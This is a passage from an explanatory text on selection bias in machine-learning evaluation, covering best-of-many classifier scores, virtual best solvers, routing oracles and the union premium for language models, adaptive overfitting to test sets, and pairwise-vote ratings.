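Trying fewer variants helped less than one might hope. When Boulesteix and Strobl fixed the number of genes and how they were selected, and searched only over methods and their remaining settings, the lowest errors were still 34% and 46%. They conclude that the choice of method causes most of the bias. The colon figures support this less clearly, because variants of just one of the ten methods, nearest neighbours, reached 33%.

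With the true labels, the lowest errors were 11% for colon and about 6% for prostate, so the genes are informative. The researchers also cut the datasets to as little as 60% of their size, but the lowest error hardly changed. Each classifier got worse on average with less training data, but its measured error also became noisier, and the lowest of 124 noisier errors falls further below the true error. The two effects roughly cancelled. A researcher who looked only at the best result would have concluded that the extra samples made no difference.

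### The best score that guessing can reach

Palatucci and Carlson (2008), in *On the Chance Accuracies of Large Collections of Classifiers*, worked out exactly how well the luckiest of many guessers should do. Let each of $M$ independent classifiers label $N$ items and get each one wrong with probability $p$, and let $X$ be the number of errors one classifier makes. As in the coin-flip contest described earlier, the separate probabilities multiply, so the luckiest classifier makes more than $i$ errors with probability $P(X > i)^M$. The average of a count is the sum of such probabilities over $i$, so the highest accuracy $A_H$ averages

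$$E[A_H] = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} P(X > i)^M$$

The normal approximation is unnecessary here, which matters on small tests. The number of classes also makes no difference except through $p$.

Palatucci and Carlson use the example of a smaller contest of the same kind, an office football pool in which 200 people each predict 20 games by flipping a coin. A typical guesser gets ten games wrong, while the winner should get about four wrong, or 80% right. They call the difference between the two error counts, here about six games, the "multiplicity gap".

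For 124 coin-flipping classifiers and the 102 prostate samples, the theorem gives a lowest error of about 37%. The lowest error among the real variants was 41%, probably because many of them were versions of the same method and misclassified the same samples. Palatucci and Carlson expected this, and they regard their figure as an upper limit on how far chance can lower the error, because it assumes that the classifiers are independent and that all of them are useless.

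Palatucci and Carlson wanted to choose which genes or brain signals to keep by training a separate classifier on each one and checking it on a few held-out examples. One of their two test cases used the same colon data, with 2,000 genes and about 30 validation samples at a time. By the theorem, the best gene would reach about 80% accuracy even if every gene were useless. That figure may be too low because it assumes a chance level of 50%. Palatucci and Carlson justified 50% by saying the two classes were nearly equal in size, but 40 of the 62 samples are tumours, so always answering "tumour" is right 65% of the time.

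### 179 classifiers on 121 datasets

In *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* (2014), Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues ran 179 classifiers from 17 families on 121 datasets, nearly all from the widely used UCI repository. They treated the highest accuracy that any classifier achieved on each dataset as the "maximum attainable accuracy" and judged the other results against it. They argued that if none of so many classifiers could do better, nothing would, though they acknowledged that they could not test this.

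A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, ranked first. Its accuracy averaged 82.0%, and another version of the same forest had the highest average, 82.3%. The highest accuracy on each dataset averaged 86.9%. In the earlier notation, the observed $B$ is 82.3 and the observed $M$ is 86.9.

It is hard to tell how much of this 4.6-point gap is headroom. The datasets range from 10 items to 130,064, and 55 of the 121 have fewer than 500. Suppose 20 of the classifiers were equally good on a dataset of 200 items, with a true accuracy of 82% and a correlation of 0.6 between their errors. The best score among them would be about 3.2 points above their true accuracy. On 5,000 items, the excess would be about 0.6 points. Luck could therefore account for much of the gap on the small datasets but very little of it on the large ones.

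Not all 179 classifiers were competitive. Nine averaged about 49% accuracy, the same as always predicting the most common class. But the researchers tried several settings for many of the classifiers, running 241,637 experiments in total, or about 11 for each pairing of a classifier with a dataset.

Fernández-Delgado and colleagues also counted how often each classifier came top. The highest share was 13.2% of the datasets, which they took as confirmation that no classifier is best for most problems. The ten equal learners above show why that doesn't follow. Their wins are random, so each comes top on only about 10% of the tasks. A classifier that was truly best on every dataset by a small margin would also lose most of the time to rivals that scored higher by chance. But 13.2% is far more than the 0.6% expected if all 179 classifiers were equal, so real differences in ability certainly played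 a part.

### Missing held-out data and failed runs

Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016), in *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?*, replied that the accuracies were biased. For 102 of the datasets, Fernández-Delgado and colleagues had chosen each classifier's settings by its accuracy on half of the items, then tested it on folds drawn from all of them. About half of the test items had therefore already been used to choose the settings. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues had argued that this was harmless because the two sets of items were different, but Wainberg and colleagues answered that the sets would have to share no items. The overlap favours classifiers with many settings to tune, and it adds to the selection bias from taking the best score on each dataset.

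They also found that the four test folds overlapped. The smallest dataset, *trains*, has 10 items, and its folds contain items 2 and 9, 4 and 9, 4 and 9 again, and 4 and 7. Items 4 and 9 are each tested three times and six items are never tested, so the "maximum attainable accuracy" for this dataset is based on four items.

Another problem was that the original study averaged different classifiers over different datasets. It left a dataset out of a classifier's average if the classifier could not process it, which happened in 449 cases, about 2% of the total. Wainberg and colleagues recalculated the averages of the top eight classifiers on only the datasets that all eight had completed. The last column below gives each classifier's average percentage of the maximum from the original study, which listed only the 20 highest.

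| Classifier | Original average | Corrected average | Failed datasets | Percentage of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (elm_kernel) | 81.96 | 81.84 | 7 | not in the top 20 |
| Random forest (rf) | 82.30 | 81.78 | 1 | 93.6 |
| Random forest (rforest) | 81.93 | 81.58 | 1 | 93.3 |
| Random forest (parRF) | 81.96 | 81.32 | 0 | 94.1 |
| Support vector machine (svm_C) | 81.81 | 81.30 | 2 | 92.3 |
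| Support vector machine (svmRadialCost) | 81.43 | 81.17 | 6 | not in the top 20 |
| Support vector machine (svmPoly) | 81.19 | 81.06 | 6 | not in the top 20 |
| Support vector machine (svmRadial) | 81.04 | 80.82 | 6 | not in the top 20 |

A neural network now comes first, by an insignificant 0.06 points. The original study's tests had found no significant difference between the top-ranked forest and the other seven. That forest beat the leading support vector machine on 56 datasets and lost to it on 55, and Wainberg and colleagues put the average difference between them at about 0.007 points. The three forests in the table are one algorithm with different wrappers and settings, so their high ranks count as a single success.

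The reply shows that several methods tie for first place, but it does not overturn the finding that random forests are very good. Although averaging over more than 100 datasets reduces the effect of luck on any one classifier's score to a small amount, the leaders' scores are so close that their order still depends on luck.

### Percentages of an inflated maximum

The main result of the 179-classifier study is that the best forest achieves 94.1% of the maximum accuracy. The researchers divided the forest's accuracy on each dataset by the highest accuracy any classifier achieved there, then averaged the ratios. The missing 5.9% can naturally be read as room for improvement, and Fernández-Delgado and colleagues go further, stating that shortfalls from the maximum are always due to the classifier's limitations.

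In the ten-learner example, all the learners are equally good, so each truly achieves 100% of the maximum. But the reported maximum is about 77.1%, and a score of 70% is only about 91% of that. This is lower than the forest's 94.1%, even though the entire shortfall from 100% is due to luck.

A learner's percentage of the maximum also depends on which other learners are in the portfolio. With 179 equal learners instead of 10, the top score on each task would average about 82%, and every learner would appear to achieve only about 85% of the maximum, even though none had become worse. Percentages from studies with different portfolios are therefore not comparable. Neither are percentages on small and large datasets within one study, because the maximum is more inflated on small datasets.

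This bias works against the forest, so it doesn't undermine the claim that the forest is close to the best of the 179. But the forest may not be close to the best attainable, because a classifier outside the portfolio might do much better on some datasets. The observed maximum would then be too low an estimate of what is possible. The two errors run in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the study which is larger.

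Failed runs probably also distort the percentages. The four classifiers in the table with six or seven failures are all missing from the top 20 by percentage of the maximum, even though their average accuracies are within about a point of the forest's. The study may have left failures out of the average accuracies but counted them as zero in the percentages. That would explain the gap, since seven failures in 121 data sets would lower a classifier's percentage by nearly six points. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues attributed the neural network's absence from the list to unstable behaviour.

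### Joining the top scores of different models

Public claims about AI often combine top scores from different models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the scores of two leading models on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The index has separate versions for mathematics and software engineering.

| | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
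|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 164 | below 170 | 167 |
| Top score | 166 | 170 | 167 |

A claim that combined the scores of 170 and 167 would not be true of either model. Someone who chose GPT-6 Astra for its mathematics score would get a model that scored 164 in software engineering.

Both companies have since released newer models, and each still leads on some tasks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at building interactive 3D scenes (1318 to 1271) and on a robotics test (79 to 75), but behind it on physics reasoning and factual knowledge. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 78 on the robotics test, so luck may well have decided which OpenAI model scored highest there.

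Readers can easily mistake a composite of different models' best scores for a description of one system. Stanford HAI wrote that AI models can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't reliably read an analog clock. Google's Gemini Deep Think won the medal, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High had the best clock-reading score, about 50%. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026) attributes that score to "the same top-tier model" that won the medal. Stanford's chart of clock-reading scores doesn't include Deep Think. The best Google model in the chart, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read 32.2% of the clocks correctly, so a single model may be more uneven than the composite suggests.

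The same article reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. Those figures come from the Stanford HAI comparison with human performance described earlier, so they appear to be percentages of the human baseline, not of problems solved. In Stanford's chart of actual scores from February 2026, the best model solved 76.8% of the problems.

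## Choosing the best system for each single problem

Suppose a portfolio contains five copies of one language model, and each copy has an independent 60% chance of answering any item correctly. The per-item oracle misses an item only if all five copies fail, which happens with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the oracle scores 99%. A selector that must pick one copy before seeing any answers scores 60% whichever copy it picks, so the 39-point gap is entirely due to luck.

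The per-item oracle is a valid ceiling for selectors because none can beat it, but it can be far too high when the systems answer at random. Researchers often treat the distance to this ceiling as room for better selection, so they can greatly overestimate that room.

### When the 99% is attainable

Someone can reach 99% by running all five copies, checking the answers and keeping a correct one. This takes five times the computing and a reliable way to check answers, which some problems have. For example, anyone can substitute a solver's values into a logical formula to see whether they satisfy it, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof. The portfolio adds nothing here, since running one copy five times gives the same result.

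Accuracy is lower when the check is imperfect. If the check accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten, and the user keeps the first answer it accepts, the user is right about 93% of the time. With no check, a majority vote over the five answers is right 68% of the time if only one wrong answer is possible, and more often if the wrong answers differ from each other.

So 99% is a fair estimate of what five attempts and a perfect check can do, but not of what choosing among the copies can do.

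### Solvers with random running times

The same problem arose in solver research, where the per-item oracle is called the virtual best solver. Much of this research concerns satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true under some assignment of true and false to its variables. Many SAT solvers make random choices, so their running time on one formula can vary widely. Researchers usually ran each solver once per instance and recorded the fastest time.

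Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, showed that this makes the virtual best solver look faster than any selector could be. If $T_j$ is the running time of solver $j$ on an instance and the runs are independent, the fastest time exceeds $t$ only if every solver's time does:

$$P(\min_j T_j > t) = \prod_j P(T_j > t)$$

Cameron and colleagues applied this to portfolios made of copies of one solver. Suppose the solver's running times average 700 seconds and follow an exponential distribution, which fits many randomised SAT solvers well. The fastest of $n$ copies then averages $700/n$ seconds, so 20 copies would appear to take 35 seconds, but a selector would still need 700 on average. The effect is smaller under another common distribution, a Weibull with shape 1.5 and scale 700, because very short runs are rarer. Even so, taking the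 fastest of 20 copies lowers the average from about 630 seconds to about 86.

Cameron and colleagues point out that one randomised solver is enough to cause the bias, provided the portfolio has at least one other member. Suppose solver A always takes 100 seconds and solver B takes either 50 or 250 seconds with equal probability. A perfect selector picks A, which is faster on average, and takes 100 seconds. The virtual best solver takes 50 seconds half the time and 100 otherwise, for an average of 75.

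To measure the bias on real solvers, the researchers first ran every working entrant from the 2007 to 2014 SAT competitions once on a large set of instances. Randomised solvers supplied 81% of the fastest runs on randomly generated formulas but only 4% on formulas from applications, so there was little room for bias on the application formulas. The researchers then ran each of 21 randomised solvers 50 times on each of 50 random formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per run.

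With 50 runs of each solver on each formula, they could estimate which solver had the best expected time on each formula and compare an oracle that always picks that solver with the usual oracle. The scores below are penalised average times, which count a failed run as 50,000 seconds, ten times the time limit.

| | Penalised average time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Single best solver | 21,350 |
| Best expected solver for each formula | 8,367 |
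| Usual virtual best solver, from single runs | 5,961 |

The penalty for failed runs accounts for most of each average. For example, the single best solver must have failed on 36% to 43% of its runs to average 21,350 seconds.

The usual virtual best solver is 15,389 seconds faster than the single best solver. About 16% of this gap (2,406 seconds) is luck, and the other 12,983 seconds is headroom. A perfect selector would seem to close only 84% of the gap, and its designers might waste time looking for the rest. The true share of luck is probably a little higher, because Cameron and colleagues used the same 50 runs to pick the best solver and to score it. Both oracle scores are also fairly uncertain, because they come from only 50 formulas.

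The bias grew as the researchers added randomly chosen solvers to the best one for each formula, though how much it grew depended heavily on which solvers they added. The bias shrank when they averaged several runs of each solver before taking the minimum. The same pattern appeared with 12 solvers on 44 small, hard formulas from the sgen generator.

The 5,961-second figure is still useful for someone who runs all 21 solvers in parallel, because they would need about that long. Cameron and colleagues object only to using it as a target for selectors that run one solver.

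### A benchmark that selectors could not beat

Researchers also use the virtual best solver to score selectors. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff, 2018) reported the percentage of the gap between the single best solver and the virtual best solver that each selector failed to close. A selector that matches the virtual best solver scores 0%, and one that matches the single best solver scores 100%.

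On SAT12-RAND, a set of random formulas with 31 solvers, the virtual best solver was 12 times as fast as the single best solver. The best selector in 2015 closed 23% of the gap between them, and the median selector closed none of it. The data came from single runs of mostly randomised solvers. Lindauer and colleagues, citing Cameron and colleagues, advised against using the benchmark and planned to remove it from their library.

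Inflation of the size that Cameron and colleagues measured would explain only about 16 of the 77 points, though it may have been larger on SAT12-RAND. Single runs can also make a selector worse, because it learns from records of which solver was fastest on each formula, and those records may partly reflect luck. Selectors can still work well on random formulas. On SAT11-RAND, an older set with nine solvers, the best selector left only 4% of the gap unclosed.

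### The single-commit ceiling

Language models' answers also vary from run to run. A selector that commits to one model per problem can do no better than always picking the model most likely to solve that problem. Chen (2026) calls this limit the single-commit ceiling in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* The paper gives the theory behind Chen's measurements on three models, described earlier.

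Let $p_{ji}$ be the probability that system $j$ solves item $i$ on a fresh attempt. Over $N$ items, the single best system's true score $B$, the single-commit ceiling $C$ and the union $U$ are

$$B = \max_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_{ji} \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j p_{ji} \qquad U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big[1 - \prod_j (1-p_{ji})\Big]$$

The union is the average score of a per-item oracle that sees one fresh answer from each system. Its distance from the single best system splits into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

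$$U - B = (C - B) + (U - C)$$

The first part, $C - B$, is headroom. The second, $U - C$, is the gain from having several chances to be lucky, which Chen calls the union premium. For the five copies, $B$ and $C$ are both 60% and $U$ is 99%, so the entire 39-point gap is union premium.

The formula for $U$ assumes that, on a given item, one model's success on an attempt doesn't affect another's. This is reasonable when each model generates its answer separately, and it is weaker than assuming that models fail on different items, because shared difficulty already lowers every model's probability on a hard item. Without this assumption, the probabilities don't determine how often at least one model succeeds. If two models each solve an item half of the time, that rate could be 50%, if they always succeed together, or 100%, if one succeeds whenever the other fails. When Chen paired up the stored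 answers of 11 models and counted how often at least one was right, the results were within 0.3 points of the formula.

The table gives Chen's estimates, in per cent, for those 11 open models and the three newer ones. The estimates are based on 30 answers from each model to each problem.

| Models and benchmark | Ceiling | Union | Premium (points) | Problems with a premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
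| 11 models, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.0 | 99.4 | 0.37 | 13 of 500 |
| 11 models, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 87.7 | 91.3 | 3.54 | 113 of 500 |
| 11 models, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.7 | 87.8 | 5.10 | 73 of 198 |
| 3 newer models, MATH-500 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 0.59 | 38 of 500 |

A problem has a premium only if no model always solves it and at least two models sometimes do. For the 11 models, the premium on such problems averaged 14 to 16 points on each of the three benchmarks. GPQA has a larger overall premium than GSM8K because it has many more of these problems.

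Headroom was larger than the premium in both cases where Chen gives the best single model's score. On GSM8K, the best of the 11 models was right 96.3% of the time, so headroom was about 2.7 points and the premium was 0.37. For the three newer models, headroom was 1.27 points and the premium was 0.59.

The newer models' premium is a sixth of the older models' on the same 500 problems. Two of the three newer models are reasoning models that solved more than 430 of the problems on all 30 attempts, and a second model can't improve the results on those problems. But the two studies also used different numbers of models, answer length limits and randomness settings, so Chen doesn't attribute the drop to the models' strength alone.

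The three-model study also includes a real case like the five copies. When Chen called the smallest model, Nemotron Nano 9B, three times and kept any correct answer, the score was 97.99%, the same as from calling each of the three models once. So the union's advantage over the ceiling required extra attempts but not different models. Extra attempts can't always replace a better model, though. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of the three, solved only 91.0% of the problems even when one success in 30 attempts was enough.

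### One stored answer per model

Many benchmarks store only one answer from each model to each problem. Every estimated probability of a correct answer is then 0 or 1, so the estimated ceiling equals the estimated union, and we can't tell from the data how much of the oracle's lead is headroom.

The oracle score also depends on which answer the benchmark happened to store. With only Llama 3.3 70B and Nemotron Super 49B in the portfolio, it ranged from 95.2% to 98.0%, although the true headroom was only about 0.6 points and the premium about 0.2. The lowest score was below the better model's long-run accuracy of 96.1%, while the highest would have suggested a gain of almost two points over that accuracy.

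### Estimating the ceiling

Storing more answers helps, but taking the highest observed success rate among the models on each item still overestimates the ceiling, because it is again a maximum of noisy scores. With ten attempts each, the highest success rate among the five copies averages 77%, and with 30 attempts it averages about 70%, though the true ceiling is 60%. The error is usually much smaller for real models, because on most items at least one model nearly always succeeds or all of them nearly always fail.

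Chen derives an upper limit of $\sqrt{\ln J/(2k)}$ on this error for $J$ models with $k$ answers each. With 11 models and 30 answers the limit is 20 points, which Chen considers too loose to be useful. The estimate of the ceiling is too high on average and the estimate of the union is unbiased, so the estimated premium tends to be too low.

One remedy is to use some of the attempts to choose the best system for each problem and the rest to score it. On average, this cross-validated score can't be too high, because it reflects the chosen system's true ability, which can't exceed that of the best system. It may be too low, because a choice based on fewer attempts is more often wrong. The true ceiling therefore lies, on average, between the cross-validated score and the ordinary estimate, which uses the same attempts for choosing and scoring.

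*When Self-Consistency Backfires* used this method for its portfolio of voting rules, and the hindsight gains of 14 and 17 points fell by 2.2 and 2.6. Each half of the split had only 32 answers, so the method could not cover votes over all 64. A further check that included votes over every available answer estimated the overstatement at 4 to 5 points. The paper concludes that the achievable gain was more likely 10 to 12 points for the Qwen model and 11 to 14 for the Llama model.

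Another remedy is to count an option only if it succeeds twice. In *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-Time Versatility of LLMs*, Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026) studied a portfolio whose options are different routes through the layers of one model. A route may skip some layers or run others twice. The researchers had reason to distrust routes chosen in hindsight, because two thirds of the routes that had seemed to work on a set of visual puzzles failed when they reordered the answer choices.

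They therefore ran every route a second time and credited a question only if the same route was right both times. They did this at several stages in the training of two small models. In the early stages, before the models had learned to follow instructions, this requirement lowered the oracle's score by 16 to 26 points. In later stages it lowered the score by 4 to 10 points, because the models' answers varied less. The reduced score was still 18 to 24 points above the standard route's score for one model and 6 to 19 points above it for the other.

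Štefánik and colleagues call their two-success score a conservative floor, because a good route that sometimes fails has to succeed twice. This holds for a single route but not for a large portfolio. The table shows the different methods applied to the five copies.

| Method | Score for five copies |
|---|---|
| Any copy right on one attempt | 99% |
| Same copy right on two attempts | 89% |
| Highest success rate over 10 attempts | 77% |
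| Choose a copy on one attempt, score it on another | 60% |
| True single-commit ceiling | 60% |

Requiring two successes still overstates the ceiling by 29 points, because one of the five copies often succeeds twice by luck. Štefánik and colleagues had 11 options. If each had an independent 50% chance of success on each run of a question, at least one would succeed twice about 96% of the time. Some of the remaining headroom may therefore be luck, especially at the early stages. Choosing a route on the first run and scoring it on the second would avoid this problem with the same data.

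### Items that every model fails

The per-item oracle's score is 100% minus the share of items that every system fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026; not the Chen cited above) proposes measuring this share before building a selector. If all the models fail on 5% of a test set and the best one already scores 94%, no selector, vote or other rule that returns one of their answers can gain more than one point on that test set. The measurement needs only one set of graded answers. It can show that a selector isn't worth building, but not that one is, because a real selector may be unable to match the oracle's score.

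The shared failure rate is hard to guess from other statistics, including the correlations between pairs of models. Suppose three models each fail on half of the items, and any two of them fail together on a quarter, as independent models would. If every item has either no failures or two, the oracle scores 100%. If every item has either one failure or three, all three models fail together on a quarter of the items and the oracle scores 75%.

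Josef Chen found that correlations between pairs of models can lead to underestimates of how often every model fails on the same problem. On MATH-500, all 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%, and a more detailed version predicted 2.3%. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, and the 95% interval is 3.0% to 8.1%.

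Strict grading or limits on answer length probably account for some of those 17 failures, and so for part of the 5.2%. In the study of three models, all 500 MATH-500 problems were solved by at least one model at least once in 30 attempts. None of the three was among the strongest models of 2026, so they seem unlikely to have solved problems that 67 others could not.

Grading errors affect an oracle more than a single model, because the oracle needs only one accepted answer. If 13 models all fail an item and the grader wrongly accepts 2% of wrong answers, independently for each model, the oracle gets credit for the item 23% of the time. Josef Chen regraded all the answers after discovering that the first grading program's accuracy figure for one model was off by 26 points.

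The choice of grader can change the apparent value of selection by more than most of the headroom figures above. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) compares two ways of grading about 207,000 answers on six benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gain available from routing was 28.9 points when an answer had to match the reference exactly and 15.9 when a language model judged it. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, the gain was larger with the judge, at 50.7 points compared with 40.4 for exact matching.

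Even an accurately graded oracle may score far higher than selectors can. On a mixture of four benchmarks, the best of Josef Chen's 15 models scored 92.3% and the oracle 96.7%. On the harder MMLU-Pro, they scored 85.0% and 97.0%. Chen tried four selectors on the mixture, and they gained essentially nothing over the best single model. One of them, GPT-5-mini with a description of each model's strengths, picked the same model for every question. Chen concludes that little about a question indicates which model will get it right. Part of the 4.4-point gap on the mixture could also come from luck, since the oracle has 15 chances to be right on each question. The study doesn't separate the two explanations.

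### *The Capability Frontier*

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Capability Frontier: Benchmarks miss 82% of model performance* that ordinary benchmark scores understate what systems can do. A benchmark usually reports one model on one attempt, while a user can switch between models and try several times.

Fowler and colleagues ran 21 models ten times on every question of 16 benchmarks, most of which test programming. They compared each benchmark's top model with several hypothetical choosers. The first knows every model's true chance of success on each question and picks one model for each question, so its score is the single-commit ceiling. The others see all the answers and use a free, infallible judge to keep a correct one if there is any, so their scores are unions.

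| | Average accuracy | Average cost per question | Error reduction reported | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top model on each benchmark | 82.4% | $0.17 | | |
| Best expected model for each question | 88.8% | $0.08 | 54% | 36% |
| Any correct answer, one from each model | 91.7% | $0.93 | 66% | 53% |
| Any correct answer, ten from each model | 95.2% | $9.34 | 82% | 73% |

The last column is lower than the researchers' figures because it is calculated from the average accuracies, whereas they calculated the percentage reduction in errors for each benchmark and then averaged those reductions. Their method gives great weight to benchmarks that are nearly solved. On a set of C++ exercises, accuracy rose from 95.1% to 99.3%, an 86% reduction in errors. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line, accuracy rose by about twice as many points, from 40.8% to 49.0%,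 but errors fell by only 14%.

Either way, 82% is a share of errors, not of performance. The subtitle is misleading because the top models' 82.4% is already about 87% of the 95.2% that the most powerful chooser reaches.

The comparison favors single models in one respect, because its baseline uses the top model on each benchmark. No single model reaches that baseline's average of 82.4%. The highest average the paper lists for one model is 69%, though that figure may not cover exactly the same data. If it does, the largest gain in the study comes from choosing the right model for each benchmark, which requires no knowledge of individual questions.

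### What its choosers are allowed to see

The 54% figure depends on knowing how likely each of 21 models is to solve a question before any of them has been asked it. No real selector has this information, and the selectors described above did not come close to using it. The figure is still a meaningful estimate of how much selection could improve scores. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the ceiling is 49.1% and the top model scores 35.8%, so different models do seem to be good at different problems.

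The 82% figure depends on a perfect judge looking at 210 answers to each question. If every model had a 1% chance of solving a given question, the perfect judge would find a right answer 88% of the time, while the best selector would get it right 1% of the time. A judge that accepted every right answer but also one in ten wrong answers would lead the user to a right answer only about 9% of the time.

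Programming comes closest to meeting this condition, because a program can be run on tests. But the study's judge uses the same tests that determine the score, and users seldom have tests that complete. Medical calculations and factual questions usually have no such judge. On GPQA Diamond, the chooser reaches 100% with one answer from each model, but 21 independent guessers would reach 99.8% on four-option questions.

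The extra attempts are also expensive. Fowler and colleagues describe their comparisons as matched in cost, and the chooser behind the 54% figure is cheaper on average than the top models. But the chooser behind the 82% figure costs about 55 times as much as the top models. Terminal-Bench dominates the average costs of both that chooser and the top models because its tasks are so expensive. On the other 15 benchmarks, the ratio is about 260. Fowler and colleagues believe a cheaper procedure, such as stopping at the first correct answer, could achieve most of the gain, but they did not test one.

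Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is idealised and that their frontier is not a deployable method. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the gains as "achievable today with existing models and straightforward inference-time strategies". The 82% figure is achievable only where a reliable check exists and someone will pay for up to 210 answers.

### How it handles sampling noise

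Unlike most earlier work on routing, the study tries to remove luck from its estimate of the single-commit ceiling. Taking the highest observed success rate for each question gave an average of 89.4%. The researchers computed this figure for different numbers of attempts and fitted a curve to estimate its limit as the number of attempts grows, which lowered the average to 88.8%. The largest correction was on BigCodeBench, where the estimate fell from 53.6% to 49.1%.

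The correction is less certain than its small size suggests. In the researchers' simulations, the error began to shrink predictably only after about 50 attempts per model, and they had ten. They therefore used a more flexible curve with five parameters, which ten points are too few to estimate well. As a check, they compared the results with those of a statistical model based on each question's difficulty and topic, and they tested both methods on simulated data. They acknowledge that extrapolating from so few attempts is uncertain.

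Noise also distorts costs. A chooser that selects for cheap answers will favour models whose recorded answers happened to be short. The average cost of the first chooser's answers was 5.4 cents before correction and 8.3 cents after.

Noise in the estimated ceiling probably doesn't explain away the 54% figure. The correction removed 0.6 points from a gain of 7.0, and it would have to be more than ten times larger for the whole gain to be luck. Choosing a model on five of the ten attempts and scoring it on the other five would give a more reliable estimate, because the result could not be too high on average. The 82% figure doesn't need this correction, since a chooser with a perfect judge does benefit from every lucky answer.

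## When the number of attempts is not disclosed

Suppose a company reports that its new model scored 82% on a 500-item benchmark. If the company tested one model once, 82% is an unbiased estimate of that model's true score. If it tested 30 equally good variants with independent errors and reported the best, a true score of about 78.2% would give a top score of 82% on average. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, similar to that of the image classifiers described earlier, the true score would have to be about 79.7%.

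Readers can't tell these cases apart. The usual 95% interval is 78.6% to 85.4% in all of them, because its formula uses only the score and the number of items. Even a rough count of the attempts would help a great deal, since the excess grows slowly, from 1.54 standard errors for 10 independent attempts to 2.04 for 30. Assuming one attempt when there were ten is a larger error, because it ignores the full 1.54 standard errors.

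More sophisticated corrections don't solve this problem. Xu and colleagues' method for estimating the winner's curse assumes a fixed pool of models. It can correct for the entries on a leaderboard, but not for variants that a company tested and never listed.

### Adjusting a system to the same test

If researchers test a system, change it in light of the score and test it again, each version depends on earlier results from the same test. The score can then rise much further than the formula for the best of many systems predicts, since that formula describes a single choice among finished variants.

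Suppose a contestant must answer 500 yes-or-no questions and knows nothing about them. The best of 301 random answer sheets would score about 56%. The contestant can do better by reversing every sheet that scored below 50% and then taking the majority answer to each question. The resulting sheet would score about 73%, although the contestant has never seen a correct answer and would still get only 50% on new questions.

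Blum and Hardt (*The Ladder*, 2015) explain that much of the standard theory of estimation no longer holds when submissions depend on earlier scores. Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit and how precisely it reports their scores, and ranks them at the end on a private part of the test set. Even a private set leaks information if organisers keep reporting scores on it. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of the ARC Prize, an AI competition whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024.

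In practice, repeated adjustment has done less damage than the theory allows. When researchers built new test sets, accuracy fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and by 3–15% on CIFAR-10, another collection of labelled images. But *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of these drops to differences between the old and new images, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) notes that the ImageNet models ranked in nearly the same order. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites a study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little sign of severe overfitting (adjustment to the quirks of one test).

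The similarity of competing models, described earlier, is one likely reason. Dehghani and colleagues mention another, that a test with many classes is harder to overfit. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that a leaderboard only has to track the best score so far, which is easier than scoring every submission accurately.

Small gains on small tests are less trustworthy. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) follows a single competition entry. Changes that improved its public score by more than about 0.01 tended to hold on the private split, and smaller ones did not. The noise in the score was around 0.005 to 0.008, so a gain of 0.003 had only a 60% to 70% chance of being in the right direction. The score could show differences to five decimal places, but it was based on 103 images. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes much larger gaps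 between public and private scores in some competitions, including one on brain tumours. In that competition the two test sets seem to have been very different, so the gap alone doesn't show overfitting.

The replications offer the strongest reassurance about the ranking of the models. If every team overfits to the same degree, the ranking stays the same even though all the scores are too high. That reassurance doesn't apply when one company tries dozens of variants and its rival tries one.

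### Ratings from pairwise votes

The best-documented case of unequal attempts is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public leaderboard of language models. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The operators convert the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the Arena's scale,

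$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

The published ratings are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a 17-point lead about 52%.

Like benchmark scores, the ratings are partly luck. A model that faces equally strong opponents wins half of its $n$ votes on average, and the standard error of that share is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. Near 50%, each percentage point of votes is worth about 7 rating points, so the standard error of the rating is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

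### 27 private variants

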